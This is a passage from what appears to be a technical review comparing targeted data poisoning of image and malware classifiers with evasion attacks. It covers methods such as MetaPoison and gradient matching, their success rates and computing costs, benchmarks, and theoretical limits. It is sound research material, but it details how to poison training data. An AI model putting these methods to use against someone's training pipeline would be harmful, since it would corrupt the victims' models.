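They argue that later steps add little to the estimate except numerical error, at least under the mild conditions assumed in earlier theory. They also found that overfitting to the substitute was the more serious danger. Poisons designed on a single network worked for its particular weights at a particular epoch but failed to steer a network that started from new random weights, and a more exact gradient for the first network would not fix this.

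MetaPoison averages the target's loss over 24 substitute models at different stages of training, to find poisons that push the victim's weights in a useful direction at any stage. The first substitute has just started training, the next has trained for one epoch, and so on. After each of 60 updates to the poisons, every substitute trains for another epoch on clean data, and any that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights. The attacker still has to assume that many small pushes, each evaluated only two training steps ahead, will add up to the intended prediction over a full training run.

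Poisons designed by predicting the effect of retraining often work on newly trained victims. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and tested ten targets from each of two class pairs, training six victims from random weights for each target. Between 40% and 90% of the victims classified the target as the poison class, depending on the architecture and the pair. A ResNet20 misclassified birds as dogs in 72% of trials. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker knew, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images achieved a 100% success rate.

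These poisons do not work by surrounding the target in feature space. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features from a successful attack, the poisons were neither close to the target nor among other images of its class. Because the attacker optimises the outcome directly, they can also pursue goals that feature collision does not allow. For example, editing bird photographs that made up 10% of the training set caused victim models to misclassify a target bird in every trial. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than producing a chosen label.

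Poisons that Huang and colleagues designed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, though poisons designed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides the architecture and training procedure. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of trials. So the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact training run, but each mismatch can lower the success rate.

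Predicting the effect of retraining takes a great deal of training. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison (two steps, doubled to differentiate through them, for 60 updates and 24 models). They report about 6 GPU-hours for a set of 500 poisons, or 5 if the attacker already has the substitutes. *Witches' Brew* also counts the clean training between updates, for 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs, and adds 253 epochs to prepare the staggered substitutes, for a total of 8,893. (Training the substitutes for 0 to 23 epochs would take 276 epochs, which would make the total 8,916.) The figures are compatible, since 6 hours for 8,893 epochs is about 2.4 seconds per epoch, which is plausible for a six-layer network and very small images. On larger networks and datasets, the same number of epochs becomes prohibitive.

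### Gradient alignment

*Witches' Brew* replaces the simulated steps with gradient matching, which compares the gradient of $A$ (the one that a copy of the frog labelled "ship" would produce) with the gradient that the poisons produce. With $P$ poisons, the attacker minimises

$$B(\delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta A(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\lVert \nabla_\theta A(\theta)\big\rVert\; \big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)\big\rVert}$$

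The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With the cosine, the attacker does not have to match the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. In a test on ResNet-18, matching both length and direction lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

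The weights $\theta$ come from one clean, fully trained substitute model and stay fixed while the attacker edits the poisons. The attacker judges each poison by how it would change those weights in one training step, without estimating where a complete training run would take them. This makes the method a one-step look-ahead, similar to the influence formula without the Hessian.

The theoretical argument concerns a victim who follows the gradient $g = \nabla_\theta J$ of the whole training loss with step size $\alpha$. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g$ and $\nabla_\theta A$, and suppose that the gradient of $A$ changes no faster than a constant $\Lambda$ times the distance moved. Then one training step changes the attacker's loss as follows:

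$$A(\theta - \alpha g) \;\le\; A(\theta) - \alpha \lVert g\rVert\, \lVert\nabla_\theta A\rVert \cos\gamma + \alpha^2 \Lambda \lVert g\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the progress the attacker gets from the victim's step, and the last allows for the curvature of $A$. The attacker's loss is certain to fall if

$$\alpha\Lambda < \cos\gamma\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta A\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

If the two gradients are equally long and $\alpha\Lambda$ is 0.1, a cosine above 0.1 is enough. (The proposition in the paper's main text inverts the ratio of lengths, which the proof in the appendix gives correctly.) If this condition holds throughout and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of $A$ shrinks to zero. Training has then reached a stationary point of the attacker's loss, although the victim was only fitting the model to its own data.

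This guarantee is limited. A stationary point can still have a high loss. More importantly, the attacker aligns only the gradient of the poisons, but the condition applies to the gradient of all the training data, of which 99% may be clean. The attacker also aligns it at only one set of weights, but the condition must hold at every set the victim passes through from a random start. *Witches' Brew* acknowledges that alignment throughout training is the strongest assumption in its argument, and tests it during actual training runs. Early on, the cosine was positive for both clean and poisoned networks. Later it turned negative for the clean network, so ordinary training moved that network away from the wrong label. For the poisoned network, the average over each epoch stayed positive until the end of training.

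Alignment at one set of weights thus carries over to others often enough to be useful. Repetition also helps, because the victim trains on each poison once per epoch. Over 40 epochs, the model gets 40 small updates from each poison in the direction the attacker wants.

In the earlier ResNet-18 test on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes capped at 16 steps, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of trials and gradient matching in 90%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, because its settings had been tuned for a smaller pixel cap combined with slight colour changes. Still, gradient matching did at least as well with a cruder prediction and a small fraction of the computation.

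This approach takes less computation because each update requires gradients for only the poisons, not the whole training set, and the attacker needs only one trained substitute model. The standard attack takes 250 steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the poisons with the best alignment. With 50 steps instead of 250, the success rate fell to 40%.

This made it possible to attack ImageNet. The attacker downloaded a public pretrained network and edited 0.05% of the training images, about 640 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the edited data classified the target as the poison class in 80% of trials. Designing the poisons for an attack took less than four GPU-hours. *Witches' Brew* estimates that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days on the same hardware, at least 3,000 times as long.

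The attack doesn't require exact knowledge of the training data either. In five ImageNet trials, victims trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, which left out many of the poisons, and the attack succeeded every time. With 70% of the data removed, it succeeded in three of five trials. When the substitute had also trained on only a random half of the data, it succeeded in four of five. These samples are small, but a method that relied on predicting one precise training run would probably fail under such changes.

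Architecture matters more. Under a tighter cap of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, poisons designed on ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on that architecture but in only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Designing the poisons on six substitute networks, including two VGG11 networks, raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, poisons with changes of up to 32 steps put the wrong label first in one run out of five and among the top five labels in every run.

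### Exact gradients through a whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues returned to the full calculation but solved the memory problem differently. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the training run into $k$ segments and saves the state of training at the start of each. It then works backwards through the segments, retraining within each one to recompute the states it didn't save, and subdividing it further until the remaining steps fit in memory.

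For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm stores about $k\log_k T$ states and repeats the training $\log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps, it needs 64 stored states and two additional training runs if $k = 32$, or 20 states and ten additional runs if $k = 2$. Engstrom and colleagues applied the method to models with up to two billion weights. Every run has to be identical, so the data order, the augmentation and all other random choices must be fixed in advance. A poisoner can do this on a substitute model, but the victim will make different random choices.

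Engstrom and colleagues found that, for ordinary training procedures, the exact gradient was often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. The growth of errors over many steps, described above, can produce such values. A gradient also predicts only the effect of a tiny change, while an attacker has to make changes large enough to be useful. If the result of training varies erratically as the poisons change, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the result even a short distance away.

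To measure this, Engstrom and colleagues train one network on the original images, one on images shifted slightly in a random direction, and one on images shifted twice as far. They then compare how each weight changes from the first network to the second with how it changes from the second to the third. If most weights keep moving in the same direction, the training procedure is "metasmooth", and a gradient computed at the original images is a reasonable guide to the effect of changing them.

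Standard training procedures for CIFAR-10 scored poorly on this measure. Several modest changes improved their scores, such as using a wider network, placing the normalisation layers before the activation functions and scaling down the network's final outputs. Some of the most accurate procedures were not metasmooth, but the most metasmooth ones were almost as accurate.

Engstrom and colleagues perturbed 1,000 training images in two directions, retrained the network at each combination and plotted its loss on a single test image. A targeted poisoner has to descend this kind of surface. The surface was jagged for ordinary training and much smoother for metasmooth training. An evader's surface is uneven too, but repeated searches on it end at similar losses. The poisoner's surface can be rough enough to make the exact gradient unhelpful, which may be why methods that use the average or immediate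 effect of the poisons do better than long exact calculations on ordinary networks.

Engstrom and colleagues then tested metagradients in an attack on overall accuracy. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, and trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data before each update to the poisons, so that the poisons would not be tailored to a single run. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered it only to 91%. That method avoids predicting the course of training by choosing a set of bad weights and then looking for poisons that make the training gradient zero there.

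This attack was indiscriminate rather than targeted. It was also not clean-label, since the attacker could change the labels and set pixels to any valid value. The attacker had designed the poisons for a victim with metasmooth training, so Engstrom and colleagues also added them to the training set of an ordinary network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker can therefore use a smooth substitute to find poisons that still do considerable damage to a victim who trains an ordinary network.

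A targeted version would be simple to write down, because REPLAY can differentiate any smooth function of the final weights, including the loss for the label "ship" on one frog photograph. Engstrom and colleagues consider their goal harder than a targeted attack, since they had to damage predictions on test images the attacker had never seen. But they did not test an attack on a single target or one with a limit on visible changes, so their results don't show whether exact metagradients would work better than gradient matching for that task.

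### The remaining cost

An evader changes only one image, so if the attack takes 100 gradient steps, the network processes 100 images. The table compares this with rough counts for the two attacks on CIFAR-10 victims that train from scratch. Those counts are calculated from the settings above, with 500 poisons.

| Attack | Images processed while designing it | Multiple of the evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
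| Evasion, 100 steps | 100 | 1 |
| Gradient matching, 250 steps from 8 starting points | 1 million | 10,000 |
| MetaPoison, 8,893 epochs | 445 million | 4.4 million |

The gradient-matching count equals 20 epochs of ordinary training. It leaves out training the substitute, which takes 40 epochs unless the attacker can download one. It also understates the computation in each step. An evader differentiates the loss once, but a poisoner has to differentiate a gradient, which takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass, according to Engstrom and colleagues.

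The gap in computing time is much smaller when the victim freezes the feature extractor. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports that, on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, one attack took 40 seconds with feature collision and 100 seconds with Bullseye Polytope. The convex polytope attack took more than an hour, so the paper's experiments did not include it. On two other types of card, both faster attacks took between 60 and 72 seconds. DeepFool found its perturbations in about a second or less, but for most purposes a minute is no more of an obstacle than a second.

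Experiments with gradient matching against networks trained from scratch took up to 1 hour 40 minutes on CIFAR-10 and up to 3 hours 10 minutes on TinyImageNet. The same paper still includes tests of 9,000 sets of poisons, with eight victims trained on each. In 2020 Huang and colleagues expected the computing power needed for MetaPoison to give defenders some time to prepare. Gradient matching, which appeared later that year, removed most of that protection. Targeted poisoning of an image classifier still takes thousands of times more computation than evading it, but it now takes only a few hours on one graphics card, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. Attacking a far larger model requires more computation to train a substitute, unless a suitable one is public.

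Computation is still a greater burden when the attacker wants to test the poisons, because each test takes a complete training run. The same poisons may work from one random start and fail from another, so a single test is weak evidence. *Witches' Brew* trained eight victim models for each set of CIFAR-10 poisons, at 40 epochs each. That meant processing 16 million images, 16 times as many as designing the poisons took. The result is still only an estimate of what will happen in the actual victim's training run.

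## How large is the difference in experiments, and does it depend on the target?

Suppose an evasion attack succeeds in 95% of trials and a poisoning attack in 75%. The gap means little without the limits on each attacker. An evasion budget caps the change to one input, for example at 8 brightness steps per pixel. A poisoning budget caps the share of training images that the attacker may alter, and usually the change to each of them as well. These budgets have no common unit, so altering one test image cannot be equated with altering some number of training images. If researchers raise the poisoner's share from 0.1% to 1%, the gap may close even though evasion is no harder than before.

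The percentage of training data that is poisoned is not a reliable basis even for comparing poisoning attacks with each other. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while varying the size of the training set. Success rates changed a great deal, with no consistent trend, and which attack did better depended on the size.

The poisoning success rate also averages over both targets and training runs, while the evasion rate averages only over targets, because an evasion attack on a finished model either works or doesn't.

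### Suciu and colleagues: both attacks with missing knowledge

Suciu and colleagues tested an evasion attack and a poisoning attack under the same series of restrictions on the attacker. Their evasion attack, an existing method called JSMA, changes the pairs of pixels that most increase the score of the wrong class. They ran it against a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, picks training images of the poison class that are already close to the target in feature space and edits them to bring them closer. They ran it against a CIFAR-10 network with 78% accuracy, using up to 64 poisons against each of 100 targets.

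The table gives the share of attacks that would work on the victim if the attacker launched all of them.

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% |
| Sight of the outer part of each image | 3–7% | 67–74% |
| The exact architecture | 10–20% | 68–72% |
| 30% of the training data | 18% | 76% |
| Some training data, with similar images in its place | 18–19% | 68–74% |
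| The power to alter some parts of an image | 4–80% | 72–79% |

The two attacks did about equally well when the attacker had full knowledge, but with partial knowledge evasion usually became far less effective while poisoning worked almost as well as before. This is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' work would suggest.

However, the design favoured the poisoner in several ways. The victim started from a network trained on clean data and updated all its layers on batches in which an eighth, a half or all of the images were poisons. Suciu and colleagues used whichever mixture worked best. The poison class was always the one the network ranked second for the target, which is probably one of the easiest to reach. The two attacks were also tested on different datasets and networks.

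One detail of the experiment does support the argument about the moving boundary. With full knowledge, the evasion attack had the same 80% success rate on the victim as in the attacker's own tests. The poisoning attack succeeded in 78% of the attacker's tests, but when the attacker launched only the attacks that had passed, 70% of them worked on the victim. The attacker and victim used the same data, architecture and training procedure, but the software processed the examples in a slightly different order each time, which changed the final weights enough to undo some of the attacks.

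Poisoning was also less dependable outside image recognition, so the strong transfer on CIFAR-10 is not a general property of poisoning. When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay succeeded in 50% of attacks on a detector of Android malware, 34% on a system that predicts data breaches, and 6% on one that uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. In the Twitter case, the attacker could post tweets but could not alter the other information about each flaw. For data breaches, the rate was 63% when the attacker could influence many of the relevant features and 5% when they could influence few. Against the malware detector, an attacker would have succeeded in 5% of attacks if they knew only 20% of the features, and in 13% if they knew 60%.

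### Demontis and colleagues: transfer within one framework

Demontis and colleagues used the same gradient procedure for evasion and poisoning attacks within a common framework. Their poisoning attacks were indiscriminate, so they don't show how often poisoning succeeds against a single target, but their evasion results help interpret the collapse that Suciu and colleagues saw.

They trained twelve classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using a complex and a simple version of each of six learning algorithms, including linear models, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests. Each victim was trained on 5,900 images, and the substitutes were trained on a separate set. The gradient procedure does not work directly on random forests, so the evader with full knowledge attacked only the other ten classifiers. When the total change to a digit was limited to a length of 1,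 this evader caused error rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the classifier. When the limit was 5, the error rate was 100% for all ten.

Evasion attacks built on substitutes also caused more errors when the change was larger. Averaged over all twelve victims, they caused errors on 11–23% of digits when the change had a length of 1 and on 60–96% when it had a length of 5. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the available data worked about as well as the others. An evader who doesn't know the victim can often compensate by changing the input more, as long as nobody notices. The low evasion rates in the previous experiment (3–20%) were probably due in large part to an attack that wasn't designed for transfer.

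In their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained victim models on 500 images of digits and added up to 125 poisoned examples, which made up at most 20% of the final training set. They built the poisons only on linear models and support vector machines, because they regarded efficient indiscriminate poisoning of neural networks as an open problem. Random forests resisted these poisons well, as did neural networks when the attacker had built the poisons on simple linear substitute models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit odd examples without changing their predictions elsewhere.

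For evasion, the best substitutes against most victims were simple, strongly regularised models (those whose training discourages large weights). The best substitute for poisoning was usually as complex as the victim, so a poisoner has to guess the victim's complexity, which an evader can usually ignore.

### The same malware data, attacked both ways

Together, these two studies give the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, because both attacked linear support vector machines trained on the Drebin collection of about 123,000 Android apps. In both, the attacker wanted a malicious app to pass as harmless, knew the classifier fully, and could add features to apps, such as permission requests, but not remove any.

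Demontis and colleagues let the evader add features to the malicious app itself. Adding five features was enough to evade a strongly regularised classifier in 27% of cases and a weakly regularised one in 98%. With 30 added features, the rates were 95% and 100%.

Suciu and colleagues left the malicious app unchanged and added ten of its features to each of up to 425 harmless apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Half of these attacks succeeded, and the successful ones poisoned 77 apps on average, which took about 770 added features. Evasion needed at most 30 added features in one app and succeeded almost twice as often.

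The comparison is still rough, partly because Demontis and colleagues kept only the 5,000 most informative features, while Suciu and colleagues used all 545,333. StingRay also copies features from the target without calculating how the victim will retrain, so a better poisoning attack might narrow the gap. Still, poisoning was clearly harder in this case, since it succeeded less often and required the attacker to alter more data.

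Most failed attacks on the malware detector ended because the attacker ran out of poisons. Suciu and colleagues suspected that some targets were hard to attack because they were too far from the decision boundary, but they left the question open.

### A common benchmark

By 2020, papers on targeted poisoning reported high success rates, but these were hard to compare because the papers used different architectures, training methods and limits on pixel changes, and often tested only one pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in its original setting. Data augmentation reduced this to 51%. The rate was 7% when the victim's model classified a mirror image of the target instead of the exact photograph used to design the poisons. This matters in practice because a poisoner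 who wants a real object misclassified may not know which photograph of it the victim's model will classify.

Their benchmark then fixed the conditions for every attack:

- Each attack faces the same 100 randomly chosen combinations of target and poison class.
- No pixel value of a poison may change by more than 8 of 255 steps.
- In transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 25 of 2,500 images, and the victim's frozen extractor has learned from a different dataset, CIFAR-100.
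- In training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 500 of 50,000 images.
- The attacker receives one trained ResNet-18. The unknown victims are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, and the rate for training from scratch is an average over all three architectures.

The TinyImageNet tests follow the same pattern with 250 poisons, except that the victim trained from scratch always has the architecture the attacker knows, and there are only 25 trials of that kind. An earlier section gave the results for attackers who knew the frozen extractor, which ranged from 14% to 100%. These are the success rates without that knowledge:

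| Attack | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 7% | 0.7% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8.5% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | 26% | – | 32% |

The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, which centres the poisons around the target, fell from 85% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 10.5% on TinyImageNet when the attacker did not know the feature extractor. This is a severe test because the attacker had only one substitute extractor, and attackers with many do better. When victim models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching, which imitates the effect of training on a mislabelled target, had much success.

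Gradient matching did better in a rerun in *SAGE* (2026), succeeding in 75% of 20 trials under the same cap of 8 steps, with 500 poisons and a victim trained from scratch. At caps of 16 and 22 steps, it succeeded in 95% and 100% of trials. The victim was always a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker knew, whereas two of the benchmark's three victims had other architectures. This probably explains much of the difference between 26% and 75%. In *Witches' Brew*, also at a cap of 8 steps, poisons designed on ResNet-18 did far worse on VGG11. With 20 trials, though, the standard error of a 75% rate is about 10 percentage points.

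In the rerun, Bullseye Polytope also succeeded in 30% of trials on TinyImageNet networks trained from scratch, compared with 44% in the benchmark. Samples of 20 and 25 trials are too small to tell these rates apart.

### Some targets almost always fall, others rarely

All these rates are averages over targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, first published in 2025 and revised in September 2026, examines how much the results vary between targets. The researchers took the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. Each of the 900 attacks poisoned 1% of the training set and was tested on eight victim models trained from different random weights.

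The average success rate was 78.94%, but few individual attacks came close to it: 58.67% worked on all eight victims, while 17.44% worked on three or fewer. A person's risk from this attack therefore depends on whether their photograph is among the easy or the resistant images, and it can be higher or much lower than the average suggests.

The researchers expected that images which clean models learn easily would be hard to poison. To test this, they defined the ergodic prediction accuracy of a target $x_t$ with true label $y_t$ as

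$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (j,e) \text{ for which } f_j^{(e)}(x_t) = y_t}{J \times E}$$

Here $f_j^{(e)}$ is the $j$-th of $J$ clean networks after $e$ of its $E$ training epochs. For CIFAR-10, $J = 100$ and $E = 40$, so the score is the share of 4,000 predictions that are correct. A high score means that networks learn the image early and rarely get it wrong afterwards, whatever their starting weights.

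They then attacked the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest in every class, which required training 72,000 victims. For planes, the success rate was 47.28% on the most reliably learned images and 93.83% on the least reliably learned. Three pictures of cars show the pattern in single cases:

| Score of the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 22% |
| 0.6775 | 90% |
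| 0.0275 | 99% |

Clean networks got the car with a score of 0.0275 wrong nearly every time, so an attacker hardly needed poisons to have it misclassified. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and poison class, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Such cases can inflate the success rate for images that clean networks classify unreliably.

Another test in the paper largely avoids this objection by comparing planes that the fully trained clean network classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. Attacks meant to get them classified as "bird" succeeded in 90.5% of trials for the group with an average score of 0.925, and in 46.8% for the group with an average score of 0.9955. The easier group had slightly higher final confidence, so a defender can't identify the vulnerable images from the finished model's confidence alone.

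The score separates extremes much better than ordinary cases. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with gradient matching's success rate was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. A version that needs no true labels, based on how often clean models give their most common answer, did slightly worse for both attacks.

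### Smaller budgets and a failure on TinyImageNet

The difference between targets depends on the poison budget. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* shows this for pictures of dogs, which are easy to poison at the usual budget of 1%.

| Share of the training set poisoned | Most reliably learned dogs | Least reliably learned dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
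| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

With a poisoning budget of 1%, the attack succeeds on nearly every dog, and the choice of target hardly matters. With a tenth of that budget, 50 images out of 50,000, the attack is two and a half times as likely to succeed on the unreliable dogs. Experiments with large budgets can therefore make poisoning look equally easy for all targets when it isn't. The table also shows that a well-informed attacker may need very few poisons if they can choose a convenient target.

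The success rate also depends on the model's architecture. On VGG-13, gradient matching always succeeded against the least reliably learned CIFAR-10 images, but against the most reliably learned ones it succeeded in only 9% of trials for one poison class and 22% for another.

The pattern reversed on TinyImageNet. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned, gradient matching succeeded on 66% and 78% of trials for the most reliable images, depending on the poison class, but on only 25% and 53% for the least reliable. The researchers attribute this to underfitting. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so predictions during training are noisy and the score may not measure how reliably an image is learned. They did not test this explanation, for example by training on CIFAR-10 with fewer images. So far, the link between reliable learning and resistance to poisoning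 is well supported for CIFAR-10 but doubtful elsewhere.

Evasion is also harder for some targets than for others, because some inputs are farther from the boundary. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, however, an evader with full knowledge who could change the inputs enough fooled all ten classifiers on essentially every digit. In the plane experiments, even a white-box poisoner with 500 images usually failed on many targets.

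### The shortest path in weight space

The score says nothing about the poison class, although a frog may be much easier to turn into a cat than into a ship. For this the researchers use the poisoning distance described earlier, the smallest single gradient step that gives the target the poison class. If $\theta_c$ are the weights of a clean model, it is

$$\delta_{\text{poison}} = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, \theta_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta L\big(f(x_t;\theta_c),\, y_p\big)$$

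This calculation is like an evader's, with weights and inputs swapped. In a linear model with score $w \cdot x$ and no constant, an evader must change $x$ by at least $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert$ to reach the boundary. An attacker who could edit the weights would have to change $w$ by at least $|w \cdot x| / \lVert x \rVert$. For a frog with a score of 3, weights of length 1.5 and a feature vector of length 10, the evader must change $x$ by at least 2, while the weight editor must change $w$ by at least 0.3, a fifth of its length.

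In a deep network, $\delta_{\text{poison}}$ only approximates the shortest path, because the search follows one straight line and a different direction might reach the poison class sooner. It is also a step size, so the distance the weights move is $\delta_{\text{poison}}\lVert g \rVert$. It is still useful for comparing poison classes. When the researchers compared the possible poison classes for each of 1,000 images, larger differences in distance generally went with larger differences in success.

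A poisoner cannot edit a model's weights directly, and this makes a large practical difference. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* compares editing the weights with poisoning the training data, with both attacks aiming to reduce overall accuracy. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, changing the weights by at most half their length cut accuracy from 92.4% to 69.8%. Adding 3% poisoned data changed the weights by 2.45 times their length, but accuracy fell only to 89.6%. Poisoning moved the weights about five times as far but reduced accuracy only about an eighth as much, because the attacker had little control over the direction in which they moved.

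### Which weights can poisoned data reach?

The same paper asks whether better attacks could close this gap or whether some weights are out of reach. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the final training set is poisoned. Training can settle at weights $w$ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel there:

$$(1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \lambda\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

Both terms are averages over examples. More poisons can cancel a stronger pull from the clean data, but the number needed depends on how strongly one poison can pull.

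For logistic regression, a common linear classifier with two classes, the pull of a single example has a limit. Let $t$ be the example's score, counted as positive if the model classifies it correctly. The part of its gradient along $w$ is

$$w \cdot g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

This is never below about −0.278, a value it reaches at $t \approx 1.28$. An example that the model already classifies with great confidence has almost no gradient left, and a misclassified one pulls the other way. Write $G = w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)$ for the clean data's average pull along $w$. If $G$ is positive, the clean data favour shrinking the weights, and the poisons must oppose this. Taking the cancellation condition along $w$ then gives

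$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{G}{0.278}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. If $G$ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 3.6 poisons per 100 clean examples, however cleverly they design them. Below the threshold no poisoned dataset can make training settle at those weights. If $G$ is negative, any positive budget can be enough in principle. Least-squares regression, in which the model predicts a number, has no such threshold, because a single extreme example can pull as hard as the attacker likes.

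*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies a generalised version of this bound to CIFAR-10 networks. It sets $w$ to the weights, one gradient step away from the clean model, at which the target is first classified as the poison class. In the earlier comparison of the easiest and hardest poison class for each class of target, the bound was lower for the easiest poison class in eight of ten cases, all except dogs and horses.

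The average bounds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attackers could use, so most failures at that budget need another explanation. The bound is calculated for attackers who can use any poisoned data, whereas these attackers could make only small changes to correctly labelled images. It also applies to only one set of weights, and there may be others that also misclassify the target and are easier to reach. The bound is therefore a useful indicator of difficulty, but not the minimum budget needed to make the model misclassify the target.

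### Results side by side

The table lists the most nearly comparable results. "Full" knowledge includes the victim model's final weights for an evader but not for a poisoner.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, Demontis and colleagues | Full | 30 features added to one app | Linear malware detectors | 95–100% |
| Poisoning, Suciu and colleagues | Full | Up to 425 apps (0.5%), ten features added to each | Linear malware detector | 50% |
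| Evasion, Demontis and colleagues | Similar data only | Change of length 5 to one digit | Various digit classifiers | 60–96% |
| Bullseye Polytope, Schwarzschild and colleagues | Frozen extractor | 25 of 2,500 images, 8 steps | New linear layer | 85% |
| Bullseye Polytope, Schwarzschild and colleagues | One substitute extractor | 25 of 2,500 images, 8 steps | New linear layer on an unknown extractor | 8.5% |
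| Gradient matching, Schwarzschild and colleagues | One of three architectures | 500 of 50,000 images, 8 steps | Networks trained from scratch | 26% |
| Gradient matching, *SAGE* | Architecture and training procedure | 500 of 50,000 images, 8 steps | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 75% |
| Gradient matching, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* | Training data, architecture and procedure | 1% of images | ResNet-18 trained from scratch, planes as targets | 47% on reliably learned images, 94% on unreliable ones |

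## Is targeted poisoning harder in principle?

Experiments test only the attacks researchers have invented so far, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a hard problem. Theorems can cover every possible attack. For linear classifiers, there is a provable computational gap between evasion and one form of poisoning. Other theorems concern the number of training examples an attacker must alter. The known ones limit what a poisoner can do but do not establish whether poisoning is harder than evasion.

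### Finding the fewest label changes

An evader facing a linear classifier can calculate the smallest perturbation with a formula. The problem stays easy if the evader has to change whole features, as with the malware apps, because starting with the features that affect the score most is always best. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that a similar question about poisoning is NP-complete. This means the question is NP-hard, like bilevel problems in general, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

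In this setting, the attacker may change only the labels of training examples. The problem is to decide whether changing fewer than $\kappa$ labels allows some linear classifier to fit all the resulting training labels and also put the target in the poison class. In other words, the attacker searches the linear classifiers that put the target in the poison class for the one that disagrees with the fewest original labels.

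The proof shows that anyone who could always answer this question quickly could also quickly solve the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. In a triangle with vertices $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, any two vertices form a cover, but a single vertex does not, because it leaves the opposite edge uncovered.

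Gupta and colleagues turn the triangle into a training set with four features:

| Example | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex $v_1$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | negative |
| Vertex $v_2$ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | negative |
| Vertex $v_3$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | negative |
| Edge $v_1v_2$ | (1, 1, 0, 1) | positive |
| Edge $v_2v_3$ | (0, 1, 1, 1) | positive |
| Edge $v_1v_3$ | (1, 0, 1, 1) | positive |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | the attacker wants negative |

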